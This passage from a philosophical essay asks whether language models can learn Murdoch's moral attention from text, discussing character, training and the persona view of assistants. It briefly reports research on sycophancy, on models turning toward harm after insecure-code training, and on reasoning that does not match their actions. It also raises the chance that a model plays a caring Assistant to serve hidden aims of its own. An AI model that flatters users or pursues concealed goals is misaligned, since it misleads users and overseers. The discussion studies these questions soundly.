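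In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) sets a higher standard. Zare argues that an emotion belongs to someone's character only if things can go well or badly for that person, their emotions form a history, and they have a sense of self that ties this history to lasting values. Zare thinks current models have some of the organisation of emotion but don't meet these further conditions, and leaves aside the question of consciousness.

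The claim that caring requires continuity is persuasive. Victor, who befriends lonely widows and robs them, seems caring for six weeks, and only a longer history shows that he isn't. The claim that caring requires personal stakes is less persuasive. A dying woman who wants nothing more for herself can still care that her nurse is exhausted, and Murdoch thought that people see others best when they think least about what they themselves could gain or lose. Text alone might therefore give a model an inclination to help, but lasting concern for someone would also require the model to remember that person. If Ben also wants a friend to feel something for him, whether a model could ever be that friend depends on whether it could be conscious.

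### An ego to overcome

Murdoch thinks people have to overcome their own ego to achieve moral attention. In her example, a mother-in-law, M, has to struggle with jealousy and snobbery before she can see her daughter-in-law, D, justly. A language model has no son and no social position to protect, so it may seem either free of the main obstacle to moral attention or incapable of achieving it.

But models have distortions of their own, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Marks and colleagues describe 2025 research by Chen and others, who found a pattern of internal activity behind sycophancy that instructions, examples or training could each strengthen. Suppose M told a model that her poor son had married a silly, vulgar girl. A sycophantic model would agree and perhaps suggest further evidence. In Murdoch's terms, it would supply M with a fantasy as false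 as one that came from her own jealousy, and M might trust it more.

So a model does have something to overcome, but it is less clear that overcoming it would count as *unselfing*. M told herself to look again, whereas developers usually have to train a model to check its first answer. Murdoch also valued M's effort for its own sake. But a neighbour who had never been vain or jealous might have seen D justly the first time they met. It would be odd to say she wasn't attending to D just because it took her no effort. If she was, a model's lack of an ego is no reason to think it can't attend too. Someone could insist that only a felt struggle counts, but that objection depends on consciousness.

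### Building loving attention into a model

Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak (2025), in *Morality in AI*, want developers to build Murdoch's moral attention into the architecture of language models as well as training it in afterwards. They know that "attention" in a model is a calculation without awareness, but they claim it does a similar job to human attention because both direct limited resources to what is relevant.

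Their most concrete proposal uses M's story. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, called vectors, and the difference between two vectors can capture a difference in meaning. The step from "man" to "woman", for example, resembles the step from "king" to "queen". Bombaerts and colleagues suggest calculating the step from each of M's early words for D to the later one, such as from "undignified" to "spontaneous", and averaging the steps into a "loving attention vector". Adding this to the representation of any person should then give that person as loving attention would reveal him:

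person + average step ≈ person seen with loving attention

At the lunch this would make matters worse, because it would describe the manager, a noisy man who humiliates people, as cheerful, which is how Peter already sees him. If M's second view of D was better, it was because she had looked at D. A correction that moves everybody in the same direction takes no account of what anyone is like, so it resembles a kinder version of the fixed picture M started with. Murdoch wanted the gaze to be both just and loving, and justice may require a harsher word. Harriet Gavender, in Murdoch's novel, needed to stop thinking of her husband's nine-year affair as a "scrape".

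Bombaerts and colleagues anticipate some of this. They admit that vector arithmetic might reduce a moral practice to an adjustment of style, and they ask what a loving response to a violent dictator would be. They also doubt that a system without consciousness or lived experience could undergo the personal change Murdoch described. The problem with the manager arises whether or not the system is conscious.

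Bombaerts and colleagues also look for moral attention in the calculation itself. A model sets how much weight to give each earlier word by comparing a "query" vector from the current word with a "key" vector from the earlier one. They suggest adjusting the queries to pick out signs of vulnerability or injustice. This might well make a model better at spotting vulnerable people, but Victor has that skill too. The analogy with moral attention covers selecting what is relevant, but not the justice and love that, for Murdoch, distinguished attention from mere looking.

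The contrast between architecture and training is also less sharp than they suggest. The architecture determines how a model compares queries with keys, but training sets the numbers in them. Several of the proposals, such as rewarding generous interpretations, are themselves forms of training. There may also be no separate moral part to redesign. The parts that Liga and colleagues found contributed to moral verdicts also contributed to other good-or-bad verdicts, even before fine-tuning. Altering them to make a model more loving might also change its judgement of evidence or table manners.

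The most promising suggestion is to show a model a dismissive and an attentive response to the same situation and reward the attentive one. To teach attention rather than niceness, developers would have to include cases where the attentive response is less flattering.

*And Then the Hammer Broke* (Ye, 2024) uses Murdoch to shift machine ethics from disputes about which judgements are right to the work of seeing and reflecting. Ye writes about computer vision, or programs that recognise things in images, and the reflection is done by humans. The slogans that may carry a soldier along are no use to a program, so to build a drone that targets an enemy, someone has to collect pictures and decide what an enemy looks like. Ye hopes that having to spell this out will make the builders see what they are doing, as a carpenter notices her hammer when it breaks.

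The hope is reasonable but fragile. People can label photographs of enemies as a matter of routine, and Ye concedes that the carpenter may mend the hammer and carry on. The essay isn't evidence that a machine could acquire moral attention, and Ye declines to call machine vision itself just or unjust. But its point about builders also applies to language models. If the people who rate a model's answers don't notice a late laugh, they will reward answers that ignore it.

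### Weights and conversations

Some evidence suggests that text can change what a model aims at. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code later expressed wishes to harm people. They suggest that training a model on an action makes it more like the sort of character who would do it. They also cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, who added descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly to pretraining text and found that the finished assistant behaved correspondingly better or worse.

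The main argument that text alone is not enough goes back to Aristotle. *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (Gorichanaz, 2022) draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor for the view that people become virtuous mainly by acting well, rather than by reading or thinking about it. Someone who keeps doing the right thing, and understands why it is right, comes to enjoy it, and the enjoyment strengthens her commitment. A model in pretraining only predicts what comes next. Developers can later let it try actions and reward the good ones, which is closer to practice, but then it is no longer learning from text alone. Text can probably shift a model's aims, but Booth also wanted a reader to notice what a book had made her want and decide whether to go on wanting it.

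Booth also thought of reading as a voluntary relationship, but pretraining isn't voluntary. Paul Moses could refuse the role that Twain offered him, whereas a model in pretraining can't refuse a role or put a book down. The training procedure penalises a wrong guess about Tom Sawyer's next prank on Jim just as it penalises a wrong guess about Huck's decision to tear up his letter. Children don't choose their first stories either, but even David Copperfield, absorbed as he was, left out the parts of *Tom Jones* he couldn't use.

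Reading a book in a prompt comes closer. A user can give a model the whole of *Huckleberry Finn*, ask what it makes of the ending, and raise Moses's complaint. The model can compare the book with others and defend or revise its verdict, which is much of what Booth meant by coduction. But if it agrees with whatever the user says, the conversation doesn't test that verdict. Moses tested Booth's verdict by holding his ground, and Booth changed his mind about the novel as a result.

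The conversation also doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Unless someone saves the discussion, the revised verdict disappears when it ends. So training, the kind of reading that changes a model permanently, is the kind least like friendship. Developers could narrow this gap by training a model on its own best discussions of books. They would then be choosing its company, and would take on much of the responsibility that Booth gave to readers. This objection is about choice, memory and independence of mind, and doesn't depend on whether models are conscious.

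Of the gains discussed here, the value of the act of reading depends most on whether the reader is conscious. The man who spent his last evening absorbed in *King Lear* seems to have spent it well. If a model has no experience, it is hard to see why its processing the same play would be good, apart from what someone later does with the result. A follower of Murdoch might answer that a true view of Lear is valuable whoever or whatever has it. But Murdoch valued M's effort as something M did, and we would need to know that a model was doing something comparable. If models are conscious, whether their reading has value in itself is an open question, and no test of their later behaviour would settle it.

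### Portraying an attentive person

A pretrained model learns to continue every kind of book, including cruel ones. Marks and colleagues compare it to an author who has to understand many characters. In their example, a pretrained Claude model completes a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants the job himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know and what David is hiding. They say fine-tuning then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. A shorter version of their account, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, describes the Assistant before fine-tuning as "pure roleplay".

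Such a model could write a scene in which Anna goes to find the new colleague after lunch. But it could write Peter and Victor equally well, so its ability to write Anna isn't evidence that it has become like her. Robert Frost likewise created a kind neighbour in his poems but, if his harsher biographers are right, was cruel at home.

To portray Anna, though, a model must recognize that she would notice the late laugh, so it must have the skill in some form. Zare notes that the patterns Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses for the emotions of whoever is speaking overlap with those it uses for characters in third-person stories. But a portrayal gives the model no reason to use the skill when nobody has asked for someone like Anna. Peter, too, could have said that the man had gone quiet if someone had asked him. To *have* perceptiveness is to notice such things unprompted, fairly reliably, and while doing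 something else.

Eloquent moral reasoning is therefore poor evidence of moral understanding, because a model may imitate the reasoning without understanding it. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, calls this the facsimile problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a likely example. Psychologists in the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg rank moral reasoning in six stages, and few adults regularly use the last two, which appeal to general principles. Nearly all the answers from 13 language models belonged to those two stages, whatever the dilemma. Some models chose actions that didn't fit their stated justifications. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that alignment training may cause it, though its evidence is correlational.

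The models skipped the earlier stages, but this proves little, because a machine needn't mature in the order people do. The mismatch between reasons and actions is stronger evidence. It resembles the gap between what Daniel said about dull people and how he treated one.

Later training would therefore have to turn an ability to portray attentive people into a settled habit of paying attention. Marks and colleagues note that a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. Similarly, if developers reward sensitive answers only when the prompt asks for sensitivity, a model may learn to play Anna on request. They would also have to reward it for noticing the late laugh while it drafts the manager's emails, for leaving friendly teasing alone, and for telling M that she may be unfair to D.

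The habit would also have to hold up under pressure. Marks and colleagues cite 2025 research by Lu and others, who found that emotional conversations could make models drift away from the Assistant's character. Perceptiveness often matters most in those conversations. Zare likewise wants evidence that a model's dispositions stay stable when its circumstances and incentives change. Developers might achieve some of this with text alone, by choosing the right stories, but they would probably need ratings and practice for the rest.

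Even then, someone could say that the model was only portraying an attentive assistant without a break. Marks and colleagues aren't sure that the Assistant accounts for everything a model does. If the underlying model had aims of its own and played the Assistant to further them, its attentiveness would be like Victor's in his first six weeks. But they also describe a view on which the model runs the character as a computer runs a simulation, and has no purposes beyond that. On this view, calling the attentiveness a portrayal hardly diminishes it, whether or not the model or the character is conscious. An assistant that reminds the manager to speak to his new colleague may do a real man some good, unlike a novelist's Anna, who goes to find a man who doesn't exist.
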